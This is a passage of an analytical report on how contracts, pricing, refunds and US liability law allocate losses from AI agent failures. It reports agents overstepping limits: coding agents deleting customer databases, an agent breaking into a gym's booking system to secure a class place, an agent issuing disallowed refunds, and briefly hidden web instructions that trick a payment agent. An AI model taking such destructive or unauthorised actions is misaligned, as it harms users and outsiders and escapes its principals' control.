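| Liability cap | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | None | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | None | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fraud |
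| Excluded losses | All damages, direct or indirect | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, lost profits, loss and recovery of data | Indirect losses, lost profits, loss and recovery of data |
| Company indemnifies customer for | Nothing | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims (US rights) |
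| Customer indemnifies company for | Any claim related to the user's use of the service or its actions | Claims over the customer's data or prohibited uses | Claims over the customer's content, applications or breaches | Claims over the customer's negligence, data, unauthorised use or use with other companies' software | Claims over the customer's negligence or unauthorised use |
| Who answers for agent actions | User, for all "Actions" | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, for all uses | Customer, for all uses |

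OpenAI has since replaced its agreement with a version that ConductAtlas lists as effective from 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes a cap still tied to twelve months, and in August the text still contained exceptions to it (ConductAtlas, 2026).

Other companies set lower caps, at least for some customers. ConductAtlas reports a $100 limit for people who use OpenAI's services for free. It also reports that RunPod, a cloud provider, caps its liability at the lesser of six months' fees and $100, and it quotes terms from another provider, Anyscale, that set the cap at the greater of twelve months' fees and $100. A customer who pays $5,000 a month could recover at most $100 from RunPod and $60,000 from Anyscale.

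Customers get even less protection for features still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to the lesser of $1,000 and a year's fees, and give no indemnity for them. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for betas. Companies often release new agent features as betas, so customers may have the least protection when nobody knows much about how a feature fails.

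### Following a $200,000 loss through the clauses

In the earlier example, a company's coding agent deletes a database on a cloud provider's servers, and the company loses $200,000. Suppose that loss consists of $40,000 for rebuilding the data, $130,000 in lost sales and $30,000 in compensation to its own customers, and that the company pays the provider $2,000 a month under terms like Railway's enterprise agreement.

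The company first needs grounds for a claim against Railway. Railway promises very little about how well its service works, and the contract holds the customer responsible for everything done with its access, which would include its agent's commands. Railway also promises reasonable security measures. If it breaks that promise and doesn't fix the failure or produce an acceptable plan within 30 days of a complaint, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. The contract also makes customers responsible for their own backups, so Railway could answer that a careful customer would have had a copy.

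Even if the company has a valid claim, the contract may exclude its losses. Railway's agreement excludes lost revenue and the cost of recovering data, which account for $170,000. The remaining $30,000 is probably an indirect loss, which the agreement also excludes. The $24,000 cap may therefore have no effect, because the company may have no recoverable losses. Anthropic's business terms are slightly more open to dispute. They mention lost data as an example of indirect loss, so a customer could argue that data an agent deletes outright is a direct loss. This argument is harder to make under Railway's and Cognition's terms, which list data loss separately.

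If a court or arbitrator set the exclusions aside and applied only the cap, the user would still bear most of the loss:

| Cap | Most the company would owe | Left with the user |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months' fees at $5 a month | $60 | $199,940 |
| $100 | $100 | $199,900 |
| Greater of six months' fees and $100, at $20 a month | $120 | $199,880 |
| 12 months' fees at $20 a month | $240 | $199,760 |
| 12 months' fees at $2,000 a month | $24,000 | $176,000 |

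The two lowest monthly fees are the base prices of the Hobby and Pro plans in Railway's *Pricing Plans*. Heavy users pay more, which would raise a cap based on fees. Railway's *Terms of Service*, which cover customers who sign up online, also cap damages and require customers to indemnify Railway against some claims.

Claiming against several companies adds little to what a user can recover. If an agent vendor and a cloud provider each charge a user $20 a month and cap their liability at twelve months of fees, the user could recover at most $480 from the two together. The model developer often has no contract with the user, because it sells to the agent vendor.

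An indemnity can make the user's position worse. If the user's customers sue the cloud provider over the outage, Railway's enterprise agreement requires the user to cover claims that result from the user's negligence, which might include leaving an all-purpose access token where the agent could find it. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the user could owe the provider far more than the provider could owe the user for the deletion.

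The exception for gross negligence, which roughly means extreme carelessness, is the user's best chance of recovering more than the cap. Under the Railway and May 2025 OpenAI agreements, it removes both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses. A provider that had already seen agents wipe several databases with the same command, and had left the command unchanged, would be more likely to be found grossly negligent than one facing its first accident. The exception therefore gives providers some reason to fix hazards they know about, but little reason to look for new ones. Cognition's terms and Anthropic's business terms contain no such exception.

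### What the indemnities cover

In each of the four business contracts, the company's indemnity covers intellectual property claims but not other damage that an agent does. If a coding agent copies someone else's protected code into a customer's product, the vendor may defend the customer and pay the damages, but the indemnity doesn't apply if the agent deletes the product. Linear, which makes software for planning development work, added an indemnity that is limited in the same way, along with an addendum on AI services, in its *Terms of Service Changes* (2026).

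One justification for the intellectual property indemnity is that the developer chose the training data and the customer cannot inspect it. Much the same reasoning applies to a model's tendency to run destructive commands. But the damage from a destructive command also depends on what the customer lets the agent access, which may be why developers are less willing to cover it. Even the existing indemnities have gaps that matter for coding agents. Anthropic's does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from combining its outputs with other companies' technology, and most of a coding agent's work is combined with such technology.

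Contracts can also require customers to indemnify their suppliers. Suppose an outsider, such as the person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class, sues a model developer. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models has to cover claims related to that application, so a developer with these terms could pass the cost to the agent vendor. A vendor with terms like Replit's could then try to pass it to the user. If it succeeded, the user would pay, even though the developer and vendor shaped the agent's behaviour and probably have more money.

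An indemnity between two companies doesn't stop an outsider from suing either of them, and it's worth only as much as the company that gave it can pay. A developer whose customers are small start-ups would still bear part of a large judgment. Anthropic's business terms leave it with more of this risk than OpenAI's do. Anthropic's customers cover claims about the data they supply or about prohibited uses, so Anthropic could be left with the cost of an accident involving a customer who followed the rules.

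Under the OpenAI *Service terms*, a business customer loses its indemnity for an infringement claim if it, or anyone using its product, "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Like the defence of contributory negligence in the accident model, this condition gives both sides a reason to be careful, OpenAI by making its filters work and customers by leaving them on. But a customer can lose all its cover because one end user ignored a feature, and the terms don't define which features are relevant.

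Its larger weakness is that it applies only to intellectual property. OpenAI offers no similar cover for a deleted database, so a user who keeps a coding agent in its sandbox lowers the risk of an accident but has no promise of help if one happens. Similarly, a user who fulfills the supervision duties in the agent clause by setting sensible limits and reviewing every action is still responsible for whatever goes wrong. A vendor could extend the bargain to agents by promising, for example, up to $50,000 towards lost data if the customer had kept confirmation steps on and maintained a separate backup. In the earlier example, that much liability would be enough to make the provider add the delay on deletions.

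### Negotiated contracts

Large customers can often negotiate better terms than the published ones. Under Cognition's enterprise terms, the order form, which both companies sign for a particular purchase, overrides the standard text if it sets a higher liability cap or guarantees a level of reliability. Customers with enough bargaining power commonly ask software suppliers for a cap of several times the annual fees, a separate, higher cap for data breaches, and carve-outs, which are types of loss or misconduct to which the cap does not apply.

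When an agent causes damage, the list of excluded losses may matter more than the cap. In the example above, doubling the cap from $24,000 to $48,000 would not help the customer if the contract still excluded lost data and lost sales. If the contract instead treated the cost of restoring data as a direct loss, the customer could recover $24,000 of its $40,000 rebuilding cost under the existing cap. That liability would also be slightly above the roughly $22,700 at which building the delay becomes worthwhile for the provider in the earlier example.

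A higher cap is also worth little if the vendor cannot pay, so customers often require a supplier to carry a stated amount of insurance and show a certificate. Anthropic's and Cognition's published business terms do not require either side to carry insurance, so a customer that wants the vendor to be insured has to ask for it.

Standard terms can also improve without individual negotiation. From July 2026, Linear's liability caps protect its existing customers as well as Linear, and OpenAI promised in its May 2025 agreement not to materially weaken its intellectual property indemnity without the customer's written consent. But competition over terms helps small customers only if they can tell which products are risky, as Shavell's diners could not, and some contracts make that harder. Cognition forbids enterprise customers to publish benchmarks or performance information about its services.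 Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral's terms forbid customers to report a serious incident to an authority unless AI law requires them to. A customer harmed by an unreliable agent might therefore be unable to warn others.

### The vendors' case for caps

In its consumer terms, Anthropic briefly defends the liability limits by saying it would not offer the service on these terms without them. The fuller argument starts from how little a vendor knows about each customer. A coding agent costs the same whether it works on a hobby project or on a company's only copy of its accounts. The vendor usually doesn't choose the agent's credentials or check the backups, and it may not be able to see the work. Anthropic says that when customers use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, it generally has no technical access to their inputs or outputs.

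Open-ended liability would also raise prices. A provider that charged $240 a year would have to charge about $840 to cover the $600 in expected losses that remain in the earlier example. Hobbyists would pay that too, unless the provider could sort customers by risk. One faulty update could also harm many customers at once. If 1,000 customers each lost $200,000, their claims would total $200 million, enough to bankrupt many start-ups. With a cap of $240 per customer, the vendor would owe $240,000.

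These are good reasons for having some limit, but they don't justify every limit in the contracts. A vendor could offer a higher liability cap for a higher fee, and customers with valuable data would identify themselves by buying it. Vendors also partly choose how much of their customers' activity they can see. For what it calls Covered Models, Anthropic reserves the right to keep and review customers' inputs and outputs, including those that pass through other companies' cloud platforms. Closer monitoring reduces privacy, and some customers would reasonably prefer to bear more risk themselves.

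The argument is weakest for safeguards that only the vendor controls. A cloud provider can delay deletions without knowing anything about a customer's credentials. A contract could keep the low cap for losses caused by the customer's own choices and raise it when a safeguard the vendor promised fails, such as when an agent deletes files after the user has refused permission. None of the five contracts makes this distinction for agent actions. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement comes closest. It allows claims for indirect losses if OpenAI breaches its promised security measures, but the cap still applies.

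### Enforcement, private deals and goodwill

Some of these clauses may not hold up in court. Anthropic acknowledges in its consumer terms that some jurisdictions don't allow all of the exclusions. But even an invalid clause can affect who pays, because many customers will assume it is valid and never make a claim. Pandit and colleagues point out that most of the services they studied refer to "applicable" law without saying which law they mean, and few consumers have a lawyer who could tell them which law applies.

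Disputes that do arise may leave little public trace, because the business terms of Anthropic, Cognition and OpenAI all send them to arbitration, which usually takes place in private. Signed order forms are generally confidential too, so the published contracts probably understate what the largest customers can recover. The terms also don't stop a provider from doing more than it owes, such as restoring a database for free or compensating a customer whose complaint has attracted attention online.

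## What prices, support plans and refunds do

Most agent errors are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. For example, a coding agent works on a bug for an hour without fixing it, or changes a file it should have left alone, and the user tries again. The vendor's prices and refund policy determine who pays for the failed attempt.

### Paying for failed runs

Model developers usually charge for each token that the model reads or writes, at the same rate whether or not the work is any good. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Anthropic also runs agents on its own servers for another $0.08 an hour. Its example of a one-hour coding session reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000, which costs $0.58 at Opus 5.5's rates, including the hourly fee.

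Suppose a company needs 1,000 such tasks done each month and a quarter of all attempts fail. After each failure, the agent needs a second session of the same length to repair what it broke, and then it tries again. An employee also spends 15 minutes sorting out the problem, at $60 an hour. The failure rate is an assumption, but agents often fail on hard work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 62.3% for Opus 5.5 on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark.

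At that rate, the company has about 333 failures for every 1,000 completed tasks. It pays Anthropic $580 for the successful sessions and $387 for the failed sessions and repairs. The failures also take up $5,000 worth of its employee's time. Failures therefore make up 40% of the bill from Anthropic, but a full refund of that share would cover only about 7% of what they cost the company.

Some pricing details favour caution. Anthropic's hourly charge stops while an agent waits for a person to confirm an action. Anthropic also doesn't charge for a web search that ends in an error.

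### Refunds and service credits

Agent vendors rarely refund a failed run. Replit's *Billing and refunds* rules out refunds for agent usage because Replit has already used the computing power. In its more powerful modes, Replit also charges for planning that changes no code. Under Cursor's *Refunds*, customers on its older individual plans may get a subscription payment back within 14 days, but only if they haven't used the subscription in that billing period. This policy mostly helps people who forgot to cancel, because customers have to use an agent to find out that it is unreliable.

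Lovable's agent builds apps from written descriptions. If it makes changes a user didn't want, *Credits Wasted / Used Without Consent* tells the user to go back to an earlier version of the project, and says Lovable does not automatically refund the credits spent. Lovable will review a case that looks like a bug.

Users disagree about whether this is fair. In a Cursor forum thread, *Charging for Agent Hallucinations*, one user calls made-up work a product defect and asks for a refund. Another replies that someone who rents a nail gun and misses doesn't send the bill back to the shop, and that bad output uses as much computing power as good output. The point about computing power is right, and a vendor that refunded every failure would have to raise its prices. It would also have trouble telling real failures from false claims by users who kept the code. But unlike a nail gun, an agent chooses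 many of its own steps, and the companies that build it can improve those choices more easily than the user can.

Computing costs don't explain every charge. In another thread, *Getting requests used without any tokens being consumed*, users on a 500-request plan complained that connection failures used up their allowance. Someone replied that this was a known issue.

Vendors are more willing to compensate customers for downtime. A service level agreement promises that a service will be available for a certain share of the time, and usually gives customers a credit towards their bill if it isn't. Lovable may also return credits that users lost during an outage. But when an agent deletes a database through a cloud provider's API, the API is working normally, so an availability promise doesn't apply. Many small customers don't have that promise anyway. In *SLA that Railway offers*, a Railway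 employee told a user that the Pro plan has no service level agreement, though enterprise customers can negotiate one.

### Retries and lost customers

Charging for failed runs gives a developer some reason to tolerate them. The table extends the earlier example to two ways of making the agent more reliable. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, and the 10% failure rates are hypothetical.

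| Cost of 1,000 completed tasks | Opus 5.5, 25% fail | Opus 5.5, 10% fail | Fable 5.2, 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to Anthropic | $967 | $709 | $1,320 |
| Employee time | $5,000 | $1,667 | $1,667 |
| Total | $5,967 | $2,376 | $2,987 |

If Anthropic cut Opus 5.5's failure rate to 10% and customers ran the same number of tasks, Anthropic's revenue from those tasks would fall by 27%. Customers would have to run about 36% more tasks to make up the difference. They might well do so, because each task would cost them less than half as much overall. Anthropic could also charge more for the more reliable model. In the last column, Anthropic earns $353 more than in the first, and the customer still saves almost $3,000.

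Like the diners in Shavell's example, customers will pay more only for reliability they can observe. They can easily see whether an agent finishes its work, and benchmarks help them compare agents. A one-in-10,000 chance of deleting a database is much harder to notice, so vendors gain more sales by reducing routine failures than by preventing disasters.

Who pays for the retry also depends on the plan. A vendor that charges a flat monthly price but buys tokens from a developer loses money on every retry, unless it limits usage. Subscriptions also do better than per-token fees in Tsoy's model, although for a different reason. Lovable charges for ordinary prompts but, according to *Credits on Failed Actions*, lets users press a "Try to fix" button for free. Lovable therefore pays for some repairs itself and saves money if its agent makes fewer mistakes.

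A vendor can also lose future sales after a bad run. In the Replit forum thread *Really not a fan of "effort based pricing"*, a user reports spending $32 on a high-powered setting that failed to fix a problem, and not wanting to try it again for now. Anecdotes and price lists don't measure how much vendors earn from retries or how many customers they lose over failures. Vendors could find out from their own records, for example by comparing cancellation rates after failed and successful runs. Even if failures drove many customers away, that would do little for outsiders, because they have no subscription to cancel.

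### Support plans and recovery

When an agent deletes something valuable, the user may need help quickly. The table lists the support plans in Railway's *Support* and those of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Railway's prices are base fees or minimum total spending, while AWS charges for support on top of its other services.

| Plan | Minimum per month | Target for a first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Railway Hobby | $5 | None |
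| Railway Pro | $20 | Usually within 72 hours |
| Railway Business Class | $5,000 | 1 hour for outages |
| AWS Business Support+ | $29 | 30 minutes if a critical system is down |
| AWS Enterprise Support | $5,000 | 15 minutes if a critical system is down |
| AWS Unified Operations | $50,000 | 5 minutes if a critical system is down |

A fast support reply doesn't help if the data can't be recovered. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked Railway to recover a volume, the storage that holds a database, that had been deleted through the API on 13 April 2026. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Later that month, Railway recovered PocketOS's data after its deletion had attracted wide attention online. The two cases may have differed technically, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any. That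 suggests recovery sometimes depends on how hard a provider is willing to try.

The 48-hour delay on deletions that Railway then added to its API helps customers on every plan. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announces it as a default and mentions no charge. Customers can undo a deletion themselves during the delay, which matters on the Pro plan because support might not reply within 48 hours.

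Providers differ more in the recovery features they offer. Point-in-time recovery lets a customer restore a database to a chosen moment, such as the minute before an agent's mistake, whereas restoring from a daily backup may lose up to a day's work. The table draws on Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, and two documents from the database host Supabase, *Database Backups* and *Manage Point-in-Time Recovery usage* (for prices).

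| | Railway | AWS (RDS databases) | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular backups | Customer must turn them on; pays for storage | Customer chooses whether to keep them after a deletion; pays for storage | Daily; access to the last 7, 14 or 30 days on paid plans |
| Point-in-time recovery | Customer must turn it on; about 4 weeks; pays for storage and network use | Within the backup retention period | $100, $200 or $400 a month for 7, 14 or 28 days |
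| If someone deletes everything | 48 hours to undo | Support may be able to recover it for up to six days | Deleting the project permanently removes its backups |

The most expensive option in the table, at $400 a month, lets a Supabase customer recover from an agent that erases a database table, but not from one that deletes the whole project. Railway likewise warns in its guide that only copies exported from the database survive the loss of a project or volume. At Railway's rate of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, storing a 100-gigabyte copy costs $1.50 a month, plus network charges. An agent with access to the whole account might be able to delete that copy too, so it is safer to keep one with another provider.

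Safe defaults also depend on how someone reaches the service. AWS turns on deletion protection by default for databases that customers create through its website. But many teams manage databases with Terraform, a program that sets up cloud services from written instructions. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* points out that, by default, Terraform deletes a database's automatic backups along with the database. Railway's API had a similar gap before May 2026. Agents often work through APIs and command-line programs, so they can miss protections that providers built for website users.

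Selling recovery as an extra makes sense when customers need different amounts of it. Supabase charges $1,200 a year for seven days of point-in-time recovery. The business in the earlier example, with $200,000 at stake and a 5% yearly chance of deletion, expects to lose $10,000 a year, so it would gain from buying recovery that prevented more than 12% of that loss. A hobbyist with $2,000 at stake and the same risk expects to lose only $100 a year and would sensibly decline.

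The argument is weaker for a short undo period, which needs only a little extra storage and protects people who never thought about backups. If a provider's paid recovery mainly helps customers who delete things by accident, the provider has less reason to build a free undo button, because it would reduce those sales. Neither Railway nor Supabase is a clear example of this. Railway charges no separate fee for point-in-time recovery, so it had little revenue to protect when it delayed deletions. Supabase's paid feature doesn't survive the deletion of a project, so a free way to undo that deletion would hardly compete with it.

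Several providers include a minimum period of protection for free and offer longer periods. Turso's free users automatically get 24 hours of point-in-time recovery, and paying users get 30 days (*Point-in-Time Recovery*). ScyllaDB now keeps backups for one day by default after a customer deletes a database cluster, and customers can extend this to 60 days. Other companies make backups optional. DigitalOcean charges an extra 20% of the price of a basic server for weekly backups and 30% for daily ones (*Backups Pricing*). Replit has introduced daily backups for live databases, but customers have to turn them on (*September 4, 2026*, 2026).

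Some providers also reserve preventive features for large customers. Railway's *Committed Spend Tiers* offers role-based access control, which limits what each member of a team can do, to customers who commit to spending $2,000 a month. A start-up on the $20 plan can still create tokens with narrow permissions for its agents, but it cannot limit its staff's permissions in the same way. Permission settings take up almost no space, so storage costs don't explain this restriction.

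### Paying for results

Some vendors of customer-service agents charge only when the agent succeeds. Fin, from the software company Intercom, costs $49 a month for the first 50 outcomes and $0.99 for each one after that. Most outcomes are resolutions, meaning the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. If a multi-step procedure breaks down or Fin passes a frustrated customer to a person, the deployer pays nothing for that conversation. Intercom therefore bears the cost of attempts that visibly fail, and earns more if it makes Fin more effective.

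However, Intercom counts a Fin conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer, even if the customer gave up in frustration without asking for a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. My AskAI, a competitor, reports in its blog post *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* that Zendesk waits 72 hours and that Sierra counts outcomes confirmed by customers.

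None of these tests checks whether the agent did the right thing. Suppose Fin sends a customer a $500 refund that the company's policy doesn't allow. The customer thanks it and leaves, and the company loses $500 and owes $0.99 for a resolution. If Fin wrongly refuses a refund and the customer believes it, the company also owes $0.99. Requiring the customer to confirm the resolution would catch some wrong refusals but almost no wrong refunds.

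Charging for outcomes may even discourage a useful safeguard, because Intercom usually earns nothing when Fin is unsure and passes a conversation to a person by default. If the deployer writes a procedure that requires a handoff, for example before any refund above $100, it pays Intercom $0.99 when Fin follows the procedure. Intercom therefore has more financial reason to support handoffs that the deployer has planned than to make Fin cautious about problems nobody has planned for.

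Intercom also offers two guarantees under the name Fin Million Dollar Guarantee. Customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month in North America or Europe can apply for the larger one, which pays $1 million if Fin resolves fewer than 65% of their conversations. At the list price, a customer with 250,000 conversations and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so the guarantee is worth roughly six months' fees. This gives Intercom a strong reason to raise the resolution rate, but mistaken refunds that satisfy customers would also raise it.

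The other guarantee gives new customers their money back, up to $1 million, if they are dissatisfied within 90 days. They don't have to give a reason, so a harmful action would qualify. But as Faughnan explains in *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee*, they must first try Fin in at least 250 conversations, and the refund covers only what they spent on Fin. A company that spent $3,000 on Fin and lost $10,000 to refunds Fin issued by mistake could recover at most $3,000.

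## Liability law in the United States

A customer whose vendor refuses a refund can still sue, and a third party may have no other way to be compensated. State law would govern most of these cases, and judges developed it in disputes about ships, fire alarms and ordinary software. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so lawyers mostly have to predict how the older rulings would apply.

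### A business whose agent destroys its own data

In the earlier example, a company lost $200,000 when its coding agent deleted a database, and it could recover little of that money under its contracts. The company might sue the agent vendor for negligence, but the economic loss rule often blocks such claims. Under this rule, a customer who has suffered only financial loss from a faulty product or service has to rely on the contract.

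The leading case is *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the manufacturer of the ships' turbines, which had broken down. Because the turbines had damaged only themselves, the US Supreme Court left the repair costs and lost income to contract law. It reasoned that commercial buyers can negotiate a warranty or insure themselves. That reasoning is close to the Coase argument and just as weak for a customer who clicked to accept a $20 plan. *East River* was a maritime case, but many state courts have adopted its reasoning.

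The economic loss rule usually allows a claim if the product damages other property. The company could argue that its database qualifies because it was separate from the agent that destroyed it. The vendor would reply that data isn't a physical thing and that the contract dealt with the risk of losing it. Courts have disagreed about such arguments. Even if the company won the argument, it might not recover much, because liability caps usually cover negligence claims too.

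The company would then have to persuade a court not to enforce the cap. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, roughly one that is very unfair and that one side had no real chance to refuse, but businesses rarely win this argument. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company used Timberline's software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. The licence limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software. Timberline had already found the bug and sent a newer version to some other customers, but the Washington Supreme Court still enforced the limit. A vendor with that much protection has little financial reason to warn the rest of its customers.

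Customers have a better chance of overcoming a liability cap if the vendor was grossly negligent. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), a dispatcher at an alarm-monitoring company ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper after misunderstanding a call from the building's engineer. New York's highest court held that a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence or reduce it to a nominal sum, and it left a jury to decide whether the dispatcher had been grossly negligent. A New York court could therefore set aside a $100 cap even if the contract contained no exception for gross negligence, but it might not regard $24,000 as nominal. California also refuses to enforce limits on liability for deliberate harm, as its Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), but this seldom helps customers who lose data, because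 vendors rarely destroy it on purpose.

Consumers cannot sign away certain rights, such as the right under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act to sue over deceptive claims about goods and services bought for personal use. If a vendor advertises that its agent always asks before deleting files, and the agent deletes a consumer's files without asking, the consumer could try to sue under the Act even if the contract caps the vendor's liability. However, courts have disagreed about how far the Act covers software.

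Many losses are too small to be worth suing over unless customers can sue together. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying about $30 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that California could not treat the contract's ban on class actions as unconscionable when the contract sent disputes to individual arbitration. An AI agent vendor with similar terms could cause $30 of damage to each of a million customers and face hardly any claims.

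### When an agent spends the user's money

A bank may have to refund a payment that a thief makes, but a mistaken purchase by an agent is different. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that meets three conditions:

- Someone other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
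- The consumer received no benefit from it.

The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given a card, password or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. If a father lends his daughter a debit card to withdraw $100 and she withdraws $500, he bears the loss.

Suppose a user gives a shopping agent her debit card details and asks for headphones costing up to $40, and it buys a $400 pair. If a court compared the agent to the daughter, the user would bear the loss because she had provided access. She could argue that the comparison fails because software isn't a person. But then no other person initiated the transfer, so it still wouldn't count as unauthorised. The bank could also call the headphones a benefit to her. Her best option is probably to return them.

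The user has a stronger case if a criminal hides instructions on a web page that trick the agent into sending the criminal money. Federal regulators treat a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing a password and then uses it to make the transfer. It is unclear whether the same reasoning applies when a fraudster tricks the consumer's agent.

Credit cards have separate rules, but these also depend on whether the person using the card had authority. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Under most states' commercial law, a business generally bears the loss from a payment order if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. An agent with valid credentials would pass such a check.

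OpenAI's terms tell users to report an agent's payment errors to their bank, but federal payment rules such as Regulation E may not require the bank to pay. Banks cover much of what thieves take, so they have good reason to spend money on detecting theft, but much less reason to look for agents that misunderstood their instructions. The agent's vendor could require confirmation before large purchases, but Regulation E doesn't make the vendor cover the loss when it skips this step. The cheapest protection for the user is giving the agent a separate card with a low spending limit.

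### An outsider harmed by someone else's agent

In the Australian fitness-class incident, both the gym and the person who lost a place were outsiders. Suppose the same thing happened in California, and the agent also crashed the booking system, costing the gym $50,000 in bookings. The gym has no contract with the user, the agent vendor or the model developer, so no contractual cap limits its claim against them.

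To win a negligence claim, the gym must show that a defendant owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused the loss. The user asked only for a place in a class, which isn't careless unless he had reason to expect the agent to break into a system. The vendor and the developer are more promising defendants if they knew the agent sometimes hacked systems to finish a task.

The economic loss rule can also block claims by strangers. After a gas leak near Los Angeles led thousands of residents to move away temporarily, local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover the lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The gym would have to argue that a crashed booking system counts as damaged property, an argument unavailable to the person who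 lost a place in the class. Other states sometimes allow claims for purely financial losses. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue a medical centre in negligence for such losses after criminals stole their personal data from its computers.

A company can be negligent even if it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. Judge Learned Hand applied this rule in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an agent vendor couldn't excuse a missing confirmation step by showing that its competitors had none either. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care for agents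 to rise quickly as good practices become established.

Safety work can help a developer in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme. According to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), OpenAI won in 2025 on ordinary defamation law, after arguing that nobody could reasonably have read the output as fact. The Georgia court also found no evidence of negligence and pointed to OpenAI's work on reducing errors and its warnings to users. Warnings are a weaker defence when an agent acts on a third party's systems, because the third party never sees them.

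#### Agents as products

Product liability would let the gym sue over a dangerous design, and it may not have to prove carelessness. Courts have traditionally applied product liability only to physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be one if it failed to do what it was designed to do. A coding agent that erases a disk seems closer to faulty software than to a misleading book.

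In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known recent test, a mother sued over a chatbot after her teenage son killed himself, arguing that the app was a defectively designed product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the design claims proceed. Tran notes that the judge was also unconvinced that the chatbot's words were protected speech, which is another common defence. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so it is weaker support for future claims than a verdict or an appeal decision would have been.

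Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that claimants will call an agent defective if it lacked guardrails, could take high-stakes actions without human approval, or had not been tested for foreseeable misuse. They may have to show that a safer design was feasible. That would be fairly easy for a confirmation step that a competitor already offers, but much harder for a better method of safety training. Product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so it leaves out many of the purely financial losses that agents cause.

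#### Agents and agency law

In law, an "agent" is someone who acts for another person, the principal, with that person's consent and under their control. An AI agent probably can't be a legal agent, because it isn't a legal person. But courts can apply agency rules by analogy to decide whether its actions bind the user. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, a principal is responsible for what it authorised, directly or by implication, and for what its own conduct led others to think it had authorised. It can also become responsible if it knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act.

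Courts held companies to the output of their computers long before AI agents existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a driver's lapsed policy so that it covered an accident that had already happened. The insurer called this a computer error, but a federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy. A court could similarly hold a deployer to a refund granted by its customer-service agent.

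*Mobley v. Workday* extends responsibility from the company that uses a tool to the company that supplies it. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley alleged that the software had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, since they had handed over part of the screening to it. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

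Frankfurt Kurnit reads *Mobley* as a sign that vendors can be directly liable for work they do on their customers' behalf. That could matter a great deal for AI agents, because they take over whole tasks. But federal anti-discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and ordinary negligence law has no equivalent definition. The gym therefore couldn't rely on *Mobley* alone to make a vendor pay for a crashed booking system.

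#### Hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into systems on their own. The Act lets some victims sue for their losses, but it expressly rules out claims for negligent software design, the kind the gym would most like to bring.

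The Act is more useful against a vendor that sends its agent into a system on purpose. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to users' Amazon accounts with their permission. A federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, because Amazon itself had not given permission. Perplexity appealed. Under this reasoning, a platform can keep out even a careful agent, which could discourage the investment in compliance that Zhang and Xu want to protect.

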